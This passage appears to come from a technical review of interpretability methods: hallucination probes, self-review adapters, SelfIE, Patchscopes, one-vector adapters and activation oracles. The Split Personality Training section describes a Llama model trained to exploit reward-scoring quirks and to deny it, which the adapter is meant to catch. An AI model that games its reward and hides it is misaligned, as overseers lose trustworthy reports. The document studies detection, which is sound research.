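This calculation assumes that the labels are correct. To test their labelling method, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The method caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, it would label 161 of the 200 wrong claims and 126 of the 800 right claims as hallucinations, so 44% of the claims labelled as hallucinations would be true. The rates may differ for errors that models make naturally, but a probe trained on such labels learns partly to recognise details that a web search can't confirm, many of which will be true but obscure.

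Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stops and declines to answer when the probe's score passes 0.5. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B alone attempted 76.1% and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10.

### A persona that reviews the answer

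*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a LoRA adapter to write a reason for the verdict, which a score does not provide. After the backbone answers, the system switches on the adapter and adds an instruction to review the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the training reviews. It wrote tasks with two background instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misconduct, for example by telling the model not to upset a user whose essay it was assessing. The target model answered under each instruction. Claude then compared the answers, with access to the instruction behind each, and reviewed them in the first person. This gave Claude evidence about what caused each answer that the answer alone would not provide. The final dataset had 28,321 examples covering 11 kinds of misconduct.

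The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were scored, and to deny doing so. One quirk rewarded answers that gave countries' populations in parentheses. Half of the test answers exploited a quirk.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
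| The trained model with the adapter, rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The trained model with the adapter, using the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The adapters in this table were trained on answers by ordinary Llama, which included no examples of the quirks. Yet the reviews described specific quirks, so that knowledge must have come from the trained model's weights. But a reviewer with that knowledge could recognize the quirks in any text, so the test does not show that the adapter had access to the reason for a particular answer. A better test would include answers that have the same features but were written by another model for a different reason.

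The last row comes closest to introspection, because the reviewer attends to the backbone's record of the conversation, as in Activated LoRA. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.8%. With an adapter trained on the quirky model's own answers, it fell similarly, from 96.0% to 87.3%. Some of the method's success therefore seems to depend on rereading the conversation with altered weights.

Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from cues in the text by pairing answers with the wrong background instructions. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma adapter trained and tested on Gemma's answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's answers. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, though they call the estimate approximate. The subtraction is valid only if textual cues matter equally in both sets of answers, and they may not.

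The adapter was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, which would leave no hidden knowledge to report. The written reason and the verdict could also conflict. Some reviews correctly described how an answer exploited a quirk, but then argued that this was legitimate and gave a verdict of PASS.

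### Length, topic and difficulty

A detector can identify errors from something that merely correlates with them, such as answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone often matched or outperformed more sophisticated detectors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's error rate on one dataset rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Gnosis compresses long answers more than short ones, so its inputs probably reveal length, and Ghasemabadi and Niu report no control for length.

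One way to test whether a detector relies only on answer length is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted answers by length and split them into quarters. A detector called the Latent Critic had an AUC of at least 0.955 in every quarter, so it must have used more than length.

The question can also give the answer away. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that if a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector can score well just by recognising history questions. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones, which provides another shortcut. Seo and colleagues estimate the model's self-knowledge by subtraction:

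contribution of self-knowledge ≈ detector's score − score obtainable from the question alone

They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a second model as a control in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained one probe to predict Llama's errors from Llama's activations, and others to predict the same errors from Gemma's or Qwen's activations on the same questions. They then swapped the models' roles and repeated the test. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 75 to 80% of questions, so a signal about Gemma's own success would usually predict Llama's too.

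Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC on two of the datasets, but none on maths. When the researchers cut the questions down to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions, which suggests they relied partly on how familiar the topic was. These probes read only the question, so the results don't rule out a stronger private signal in the answer, which Gnosis also reads.

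### Correctness or confidence

A probe trained on correctness labels to read a model's internal signals could learn whether the model judges its answer correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. This could happen because models usually judge their right answers correct and their wrong ones incorrect. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on cases where the model's judgement was wrong. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then, when asked, judge the answer correct.

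Lu subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, and used the resulting direction to score answers in a different subject. A correctness signal should rank right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Instead, in all eight tests, across four models, an endorsed wrong answer had a 57% to 87% chance of scoring higher than a rejected right one.

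Lu also separated the direction associated with the model's judgement from the one associated with correctness. The judgement direction transferred better between subjects, even after controls for answer length and the probability the model assigned to its own words. Lu chose cases where the model's judgement was confident and tested only linear directions, so the results may not apply to Gnosis. But they suggest that some detectors will miss the errors the model is most confident about.

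### Predicting an error and explaining it

Errors that look alike can have different causes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions with two candidate answers, then asked separately about the fact that rules out one answer and the fact that supports the other. For one Claude configuration, 61% of the errors occurred on questions where the model got both facts right in isolation, so most of its errors were failures to use knowledge it had. At most 5.5% came from getting both facts wrong.

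Gnosis is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so it could correctly give both kinds of error a low score. An explanation would have to distinguish them, and a grounded one would also have to depend on the state that caused the error. Ashuach and colleagues suggest altering activations along the direction their probes use and checking whether the model's accuracy changes as predicted. If accuracy did not change that way, the signal the probe uses would probably not be the cause of the errors, though the probe could still predict them.

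## A one-vector adapter that lets a frozen model describe its own activations

A detector such as Gnosis reduces the backbone's activations to a single number. To get a description in words, researchers can insert an activation back into the model and ask what it means. The frozen model writes the description, and an optional adapter only adjusts the activation before it is inserted. One such adapter has 4,097 trainable numbers, nearly all of them in a single vector that it adds to every activation.

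### SelfIE and Patchscopes

Two methods from 2024 did this without any training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) ran Llama-2-70B-Chat on a text and copied one of its activations. It then gave the same model a second prompt with placeholder tokens and the start of a reply introducing a summary. The copied activation replaced the placeholders' activations at an early layer, and the model completed the summary. In one test, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object in a text-based game. It chose correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the activation came from, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

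*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) described a general framework for such methods. A researcher copies an activation h from one prompt, applies a mapping f, and inserts f(h) at a chosen layer and position in a second prompt, possibly in a different model. The tuned lens fits this framework, with its trained matrix and constant as f and the last layer as the insertion point. Inserting at an earlier layer lets the model write whole sentences. In one example, the researchers copied activations from Vicuna 13B at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The activation from the first layer led to "Country in the United Kingdom", the fourth to a description of a royal title, and the sixth to a description of Diana. The model seems to combine the words of the name gradually over these layers.

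Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation did not contain. In one of their experiments, they inserted a company's activation into a prompt asking for its CEO, and GPT-J gave the right name 47.8% of the time. A linear probe on the same activations was right 5.0% of the time. The probe had few training examples, which explains some of the gap, but GPT-J could also have retrieved the name during the second pass. A correct answer therefore shows that the activation was enough for the model to work out the CEO, but not that the activation already encoded the CEO.

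Chen and colleagues tried to identify the parts of a description that come from the activation. They scored each word by how much the activation changed its probability:

relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the activation encodes only the mountain. The model would be unlikely to write "Everest" without the activation, so that word gets a high score. But "attraction" is a likely word after "Mount Everest is a popular tourist" with or without the activation, so it scores close to zero. This removes words that merely continue the sentence, but it would not remove a CEO's name that the model had looked up, because the model would not have written that name without the company's activation.

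### Why wrong descriptions stay fluent

The second prompt usually ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The meaning of X is". The model will complete it with something that reads like a definition, whether or not it can interpret the inserted vector.

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SAE features, mostly in Gemma 2B. They multiplied each feature's direction by a scale before inserting it, and the results depended heavily on that scale. The model gave contradictory explanations when the scale was too low and generic ones when it was too high, such as a definition of a word or phrase that refers to something specific. No single scale worked for every feature, so a user had to read explanations at many scales and judge which to believe.

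Some features are hard to explain at any scale. *Self-explaining SAE features* describes one that is active on words starting with "Char". Asked for its meaning, the model sometimes produced "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", from which nobody could infer the real pattern. Asking the model to repeat the word instead of defining it helped somewhat. To flag bad explanations automatically, the researchers settled on the similarity between the feature's direction and an activation at the end of the prompt. Low similarity often meant a bad explanation, but the measure rejected some good explanations and accepted some bad ones.

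### The scalar affine adapter

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, replaced the hand-picked scale with a trained adapter, which they call scalar affine:

f(h) = αh + b

Here h is the activation rescaled to length 1, α is a single number, and b is a vector of the same width as h. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so the adapter has 4,097. The researchers give the model a prompt asking for the meaning of a word and put f(h) in place of that word's vector, before the first layer.

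Training uses vectors paired with labels, such as an SAE feature's direction and its description. The frozen model assigns a probability to each token of the correct label, and training adjusts α and b to raise those probabilities. The error signal passes back through the whole model but changes only the adapter.

The adapter scales every vector by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount. It applies the same transformation to a direction for postal addresses as to one for sarcasm, so it can't store labels for individual features. If the model then describes a feature accurately, the specific content must come from the direction itself and from how the frozen model processes it.

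Pepper and colleagues compared this adapter with simpler and more complex ones on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None: h | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only: αh | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scale and vector: αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scale, vector and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full matrix and vector: Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

The loss is the average negative log probability the model assigned to the label tokens, measured on features left out of training. A loss of 4.834 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% per token, a loss of 1.787 to 16.7%, and a loss of 1.619 to 19.8%.

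The best adapter therefore improved the loss by 4.834 − 1.619 = 3.215, which divides up as follows:

- scale: 4.834 − 4.543 = 0.291, or 9%
- vector b: 4.543 − 1.787 = 2.756, or 86%
- rank-64 matrix: 1.787 − 1.619 = 0.168, or 5%

This is the basis for the paper's claim that the bias vector b provides about 85% of the gain. Each part's share depends on the order in which the parts are added, since b might have helped more or less without the scale.

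The full matrix did slightly better than the one-vector adapter on new features, but its loss on its training features was 0.64. Pepper and colleagues compare the full matrix to a lookup table. SAE directions spread across nearly all 4,096 dimensions of the activation space, so the full matrix can fit many individual labels without learning a rule that works for other features. The rank-64 matrix has about a thirtieth as many trained parameters as the full matrix and did better on new features.

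### What the added vector contributes

Because b is the same for every activation, it contains no information about any particular one. It can still lower the loss a great deal, because most labels are short phrases in a standard style, while the untrained model tends to write dictionary definitions. If b moves the model towards the labels' style, many of the words in a label become more likely, even if the model learns nothing about the feature.

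Pepper and colleagues examined this contribution directly by inserting the zero vector, for which f(0) = b. The model produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics" with an adapter trained on one set of SAE labels, and "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" with one trained on descriptions of Wikipedia topics. There was no activation to describe, yet the second description is specific enough that a user would have no reason to doubt it.

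They also trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals. All of its descriptions were in capitals when they multiplied the input by 0.5, which gave b more influence, but only 1.4% were when they multiplied it by 5.5. For one feature related to event handlers in computer code, the low setting gave a vague statement about an assistant explaining a new concept, a middle setting gave "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and the highest setting gave a description of a preposition. So even with a trained adapter, a user who chooses the scale badly can get a generic or wrong answer.

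But the vector affects more than style. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the activation at layer 19 for each, and subtracted the average over all topics. They trained adapters on most of these vectors, paired with descriptions written by Claude. To test an adapter, they used its description of each new topic as a search query and checked whether the right topic came first. With the best of six input scales, the untrained method succeeded for 1.3% of topics and the one-vector adapter for 79.4%.

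An adapter that output only b would give every topic the same description, so it would almost never succeed. The vector must therefore also help the model read h, perhaps by shifting it into a range that the model can process as a meaningful word. The 86% share includes both this effect and the gain from matching the labels' style. Training an adapter with b alone would help separate the two effects.

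The same shift also works across layers. Pepper and colleagues trained one adapter on SAE features from all 32 layers and compared it with 32 separate adapters. The single adapter's labels passed their test slightly more often (65.7% of the time, against 64.7% for the separate adapters), although it gets no information about which layer a vector comes from. They suggest that b may mostly act as a general-purpose token that steers the model towards writing interpretations.

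### Generation and detection scoring

Because the training labels may be wrong, Pepper and colleagues also tested descriptions against the SAE features in two other ways.

In generation scoring, the model receives a label and writes short conversations that fit it. The researchers then run the model on each conversation. The hit rate is the share of conversations in which the feature becomes active on at least one token. In detection scoring, a language model receives the label and a set of existing text snippets, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The F1 score for these predictions is high only if they include most of the activating snippets and few of the others.

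One feature's training label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", was shared by 51 features. Only 2% of the conversations written from that label activated the feature. At three scales, the untrained method described the feature as a small hill (0% hit rate), a device that detects events (17%), and a formal meeting (3%). The trained adapter's descriptions mentioned event listeners and callback functions, and had hit rates of 98% to 100%.

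An adapter can be more accurate than its training labels because it is too small to learn their individual mistakes. Pepper and colleagues compare it to a regression line, which can be closer to the truth than the noisy data points used to fit it. An error that affects many labels in the same way would not cancel out, and b could easily learn it.

Their largest test used SAE features from Llama-3.3-70B. Each method supplied six candidate labels per feature, and the researchers kept the one with the highest hit rate. For the adapters, the candidates came from six input scales.

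| Source of the six candidates | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| The training label, repeated six times | 50.0% |
| The training label and five paraphrases | 60.4% |
| One-vector adapter | 66.8% |
| One-vector adapter with a rank-16 matrix | 69.7% |

Picking the best of six scores can make a method look better than it is. If six labels each had a true hit rate of 50% and each was tested on ten conversations, the highest score would average about 70% by luck. To avoid this, the researchers selected a label in one round of tests and reported its score from a fresh round.

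The fresh round removes the effect of luck but not the advantage of having six different labels to choose from. Paraphrases raised the hit rate from 50.0% to 60.4%, about half of the best adapter's improvement over the repeated label. The adapter's candidates probably vary more than paraphrases do, since changing the scale changes how specific the description is. So part of the remaining lead, 9.3 points for the best adapter and 6.4 for the one-vector version, may also come from variety. On Gemma-2-9B, the one-vector adapter had no lead over paraphrases, with a hit rate of 38.9% compared to 39.1%.

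The method also relies on the SAE feature to choose the best of six descriptions, so someone interpreting an ordinary activation can't choose among them this way.

Detection scoring was less favourable to the adapters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter and the original labels both had an F1 score of 0.722, and the one-vector adapter trained on the same features scored 0.706. The two tests can rank two labels in opposite orders. For one feature of the 70B model, the adapter produced the label "Windows operating system release history and timeline". Every conversation written from this label activated the feature, but its detection score was zero. A vaguer label about explanations of software and technology had a detection score of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero. This was one of the most extreme cases, but it shows that a label can have a perfect hit rate while covering only a small part of what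 a feature responds to.

Like the labels, both tests concern only the texts that activate a feature, not how the backbone then uses that feature.

### Larger adapters and LoRA

The full matrix overfitted on SAE features but worked best on Wikipedia topics. It identified 82.9% of new topics with an untuned scale, and 93.7% with the best of six scales for each topic. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the best scales. Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the fact that over 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, which leaves most of the matrix with little to memorise.

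The full matrix trained on topics transferred poorly to one set of SAE features. Its hit rate was 22.1%, compared with 30.1% without training and 39.3% for the one-vector adapter trained on the same topics. A larger adapter can learn more about one kind of vector, but it may produce worse descriptions of another kind, with no outward sign that they are worse.

Most other trained verbalizers, including activation oracles and the explainers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), change the weights of the model that reads the activation, usually with LoRA. Pepper and colleagues object that this alters the model under study, although when the activation is read in a second pass, it alters only the reader.

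Pepper and colleagues also argue that LoRA adds millions of trainable numbers, which leave more room to learn plausible descriptions unrelated to the activation. This is a good argument for the one-vector adapter but not for the full matrix, which also has millions of trainable numbers. The small adapter has a narrower use, since it was trained only on the question of what a vector means. LoRA readers can answer varied questions about an activation and have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model. The two methods could be combined, but Pepper and colleagues leave this to future work.

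Larger frozen models can be better at describing their own activations. Pepper and colleagues trained full-matrix adapters for four Qwen models and counted how often the right topic appeared among the first 100 search results. The share rose from 74.4% for the 7-billion-weight model to 84.8% for the 72-billion one. When the models were given the topic's name in ordinary text and described it without using the name, the share rose only from 93.4% to 97.7%, so larger models seem to get better at reading activations as well as knowing more. Larger models usually need larger adapters, which could also explain the trend. But the 14-billion and 32-billion models have activations of the same width, and therefore adapters of the same size, and the 32-billion model still did better on average, though it did worse when each model was tested at its best layer.

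### Finding the unspoken step in a two-hop question

In the topic tests, an adapter has to recover something the prompt was openly about. Pepper and colleagues also tested whether it could find an entity that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In a typical prompt, "The author of The Republic was born in the city of", the unstated intermediate entity is Plato. They used 500 prompts that Llama answered correctly without writing out any reasoning and for which it could also name the intermediate entity when asked.

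Each prompt yielded 6,400 descriptions, ten for each activation taken from 32 layers at 20 token positions. The entity counted as found if any description contained one of its names. The one-vector adapter found it in 91.0% of prompts, the untrained method in 56.4%, and probes in 85.6%. The probes' result suggests that most of these entities can be identified from the activations without generating any text.

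Counting a prompt as a success when just one of 6,400 descriptions names the right entity is lenient. If each description had a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming it by luck, the method would appear to succeed on about 47% of prompts. On prompts where both the trained and untrained methods succeeded, 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions named the entity (roughly 270 of 6,400), compared with 0.38% for the untrained method (about 24). These averages include positions too early in the prompt to identify the entity, so the rate at the best positions is much higher. But someone who didn't already know the answer would have to pick it out from about 6,100 descriptions that don't name it.

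An example from Pepper and colleagues shows that the descriptions depend on which activation the researchers insert, so chance can't explain all of the mentions. The model had to name the country where the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born. The answer is Chile, and the unspoken entity is Pablo Neruda. With the trained adapter, no description named Neruda at any position before the word "Love". At the end of "Poems", nine out of ten did at layers 6 and 7. At the marker that opens the model's reply, all ten did at every layer from 14 to 26. With the untrained method, no more than three out of ten named him at any position.

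Training data also matters. The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics found 91.0% of the entities, while one trained on SAE labels found 66.4%, only ten points more than the untrained method. Pepper and colleagues report that the SAE-trained adapter often described the current word instead of a higher-level idea, as many of its training labels did. The intermediate entities are people, companies and places, the kinds of things a Wikipedia-trained adapter has learned to name. Some of its advantage may therefore come from naming more such entities in general. Counting how often it mentions entities from other questions would test this.

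### Why finding an entity does not show that the model used it

The name may come from the second pass. Suppose the activation at "Poems" represents only the book. When the researchers insert it, the frozen model could recall who wrote the book, just as GPT-J could recall a company's CEO, and describe "a poetry collection by Pablo Neruda", which would count as finding the entity. This is more likely because Pepper and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model could name the intermediate entity. The Wikipedia labels may also make it more likely, since some identify a topic through a related fact, such as calling Heinrich Heine the author of *Die Lorelei*.

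Even if the activation encodes Neruda, the model may not need that information to answer. In the example, Neruda appears at "Poems", before the prompt has mentioned birth or a country. The activation would be the same if the prompt continued with a question about how many poems the book contains, because later words can't affect it. The model might associate the book directly with Chile, because the two appeared together in its training data, and reach the answer without using the author.

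An experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues shows that a model can fail to use information contained in its own activations. They chose 46 two-step questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. One asked for the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. The model answered 9 of the 46 correctly when asked the whole question. The researchers then took the activation at the end of the phrase describing the company and moved it to the end of "The current CEO of", so that the model could go straight to the second step. With this change, it answered 23 correctly. In at least 14 questions, the activation therefore contained enough for the model to reach an answer it had not reached unaided. The researchers counted a success if any combination of source and target layers worked, so the result shows what a well-chosen intervention can achieve, not how reliable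 the method is.

To test whether the model used Neruda, a researcher could replace the part of the activation that produces his name in the description with the corresponding part for Federico García Lorca, who was born in Spain. If the answer changed from Chile to Spain, it would depend on which author the model had identified. If the description changed to Lorca but the answer remained Chile, the description would depend on information that did not affect the answer. The researcher would have to try several positions because, as in *MicroLens*, the model may not use the entity at every token where it is readable.

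## LoRA explainers trained on the results of interpretability experiments

The SAE labels that Pepper and colleagues used to train their one-vector adapter don't describe what the model would do if the feature changed or if part of the input were removed. Researchers can find this out by experiment and use each result as a training label. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models on SAE labels and on experimental results. They also tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can explain it.

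Li and colleagues call the model under study the target and the model that writes the explanations the explainer. To make a model explain itself, they copy the target and train either all of the copy's weights or a LoRA added to it, leaving the target fixed. They concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the copy's outputs while the explanations still describe the original. With a LoRA, one set of frozen weights can serve as both target and explainer in a second-pass arrangement.

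### What the explainers learn to predict

The training questions cover three subjects:

- **What activates a feature.** If a direction v is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names". The explainer receives v in place of a word's vector, as with the one-vector adapter. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.
- **What changes when someone replaces an activation.** Researchers call this experiment activation patching. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and record whether the answer changes, and to what.
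- **What changes when part of the input is removed.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", then answers it again without the hint. The label gives the answer without the hint and whether it differs from the first one.

The labels from the last two experiments record what the target model did, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. They show the effect of an intervention but not the steps that led to it.

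Here is how one patching question could be made for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers:

1. The target reads "Paris is the capital of", followed by a short list of permitted answers, and outputs "France".
2. The target reads the same prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The researchers copy the activations at "Rome" from the first nine layers and average them into one vector, v.
3. The target reads the Paris prompt again, but the researchers put v in place of the activation at "Paris" in each of those nine layers. Suppose the output is now "Italy".
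4. The label is that the most likely output would change to "Italy".

The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the position and layers of the change, and v, but not the word "Rome". Training raises the probability that the explainer assigns to the label. It must then predict the result for a new sentence and a new vector without anyone running the experiment. The researchers sampled the experiments so that about half changed the target's answer, because otherwise the explainer could have scored well by always predicting the more common outcome.

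### Which model best explains Llama's features

Li and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. They tested it by training several explainers on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B.

The table gives two kinds of score, both out of 100. For 1,550 features left out of training, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. For whole activations from ordinary web text, which have no labels, another language model read the description and predicted which words the vector would be active on. This second score is the correlation between those predictions and the vector's actual activity.

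| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
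| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE), best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The LoRA did as well as full training, so explaining these features doesn't require changing the whole model. Llama beat Qwen and the much larger 70B model, although the aligned 70B model came within about two points on feature labels.

The label-match score probably understates the explainers' accuracy. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and blamed the explainer for just over a quarter of the failures. Poor Neuronpedia labels were the largest cause. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label mentioned technical terms in computing, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

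### Self-access or similar activations

When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, the earlier Llama-3-8B explained its features as well as the target's own copy did. The two models have the same architecture and very similar training. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B also matched that copy on feature labels. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and its own copy scored 43.5. These results count against privileged access if the term means an advantage that no other model has.

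Li and colleagues suggest that description quality depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. On the same texts, the similarity to Llama-3.1-8B was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned version and 0.1% for Qwen. Descriptions generally improved as similarity rose. A model can use activation vectors from a closely related model much as it uses its own, but it must first learn what an unrelated model's vectors represent.

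The two results for the 70B model support this explanation. Its activations are twice as wide as the 8B model's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts one width to the other. The researchers first started from a random matrix, then from one already trained to turn the small model's activations into the large model's activations for the same text. Starting from the trained matrix raised the label score from 63.9 to 74.1 and nearly tripled the score on whole activations, although it gave the 70B model no more access to the target's workings. The random matrix was also at an unusual disadvantage because LoRA training could adjust it only by a low-rank update.

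Qwen also started from a random projection, and Li and colleagues report no aligned version of it. Aligning its activations first could therefore shrink its deficit of about six points on feature labels. The deficit on whole activations is much larger, and the 70B model was still well behind on those even after alignment.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a model's advantage in explaining itself follows from the architecture. A model already works in its own representational space, while another model needs extra alignment, so they conclude that the advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also attributes most of the advantage to mismatched activation spaces. In its experiments, models usually read their own activations better than a shared Qwen reader did, especially when recovering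 specific facts. The shared reader sometimes did equally well on coarser tasks, such as giving the gist of a text.

Similarity is still a good practical reason to build an explainer from the target or a close relative, but this test can't show whether the explainer has information about how the model uses a feature.

### Predicting the results of interventions

Patching and hint removal come closer to testing that. The next table shows the percentage of cases where the explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

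| Target and experiment | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patching | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, hint removal | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hint removal | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The other model is Llama when the target is Qwen, and vice versa. The trained copy did better every time. The untrained models were very poor at both tasks. Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen hints that changed about half of the answers.

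In the patching experiment, the copy's advantage can't come mainly from reading the inserted vector. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen's copy without the vector, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 Llama scored with it. With the roles reversed, Llama's copy scored 45.2 without the vector and Qwen scored 41.7 with it. Most of what the explainers learned must come from the prompt, the position of the change and their own weights. A copy of Qwen, for example, starts with the weights that produce Qwen's usual completions of such sentences. Because the vector had such a small effect, a high patching score is weak evidence that the explainer read the activation it was asked about.

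In hint removal, both explainers read the same text and no vector is inserted, so mismatched activations can't explain Qwen's 25-point lead. More likely, a copy of Qwen can work out which answer it would give without the hint, and this will usually be the target's answer too, while Llama would often choose a different one. This is an advantage of being the same model, but the copy may just be redoing the calculation, which doesn't require access to the state that produced the original decision.

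If this is the reason, the advantage should be smaller for behaviour that a model can't easily recompute while answering a question about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how their own behaviour would change under altered prompts, including prompts from real user conversations. It also trained each model on the same claims about the other model. The models trained on the other's behaviour did as well as those trained on their own, with no sign of privileged access. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't settle why the advantage vanished.

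Other comparisons also disagree about whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, and the answer seems to depend on what it has to explain. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, no better than they predicted other models'.

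### How much training data a copy needs

Li and colleagues also found that a copy of the target model learns from far fewer examples than a different model does. They trained explainers on 1,024 features from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8% of those available. The copy of Llama reached 71% of its final label score, about 54 points out of 100, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score, about 25 points.

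The paper describes self-explanation as about a hundred times more data-efficient than reusing the label of the most similar training feature. Label reuse scored 58.5 with the full training set, slightly above the 54 that Llama's copy reached with 0.8% of the data, but Llama's copy was already ahead on the three measures that test descriptions against the activations themselves. The claim is therefore roughly right, although 0.8% is still about 32,000 labelled features. Llama's copy also improved faster than Qwen at the start, as expected if similarity to the explained model helps, since Qwen has to learn a projection before it can use the labels.

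### Activation oracles

Each of these explainers answers one kind of question in a fixed format. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LoRA explainers to answer any question about a set of activations. An activation oracle receives a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review is positive. After the oracle's second block, the activation h at each placeholder gains one of the target's activations, v, rescaled to the same length:

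h ← h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations. For the main open-weight models, the adapter is a rank-64 LoRA, which the researchers switch off whenever the model runs as the target. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 is the only one in which they trained every weight.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is in the present tense. The last 64,000 are questions about the instructions a model was following, such as whether it was told to talk like a pirate. Nearly all of these labels come from the text the target read, not from experiments on the target. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding SAE labels, but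 the results were mixed and they left the labels out.

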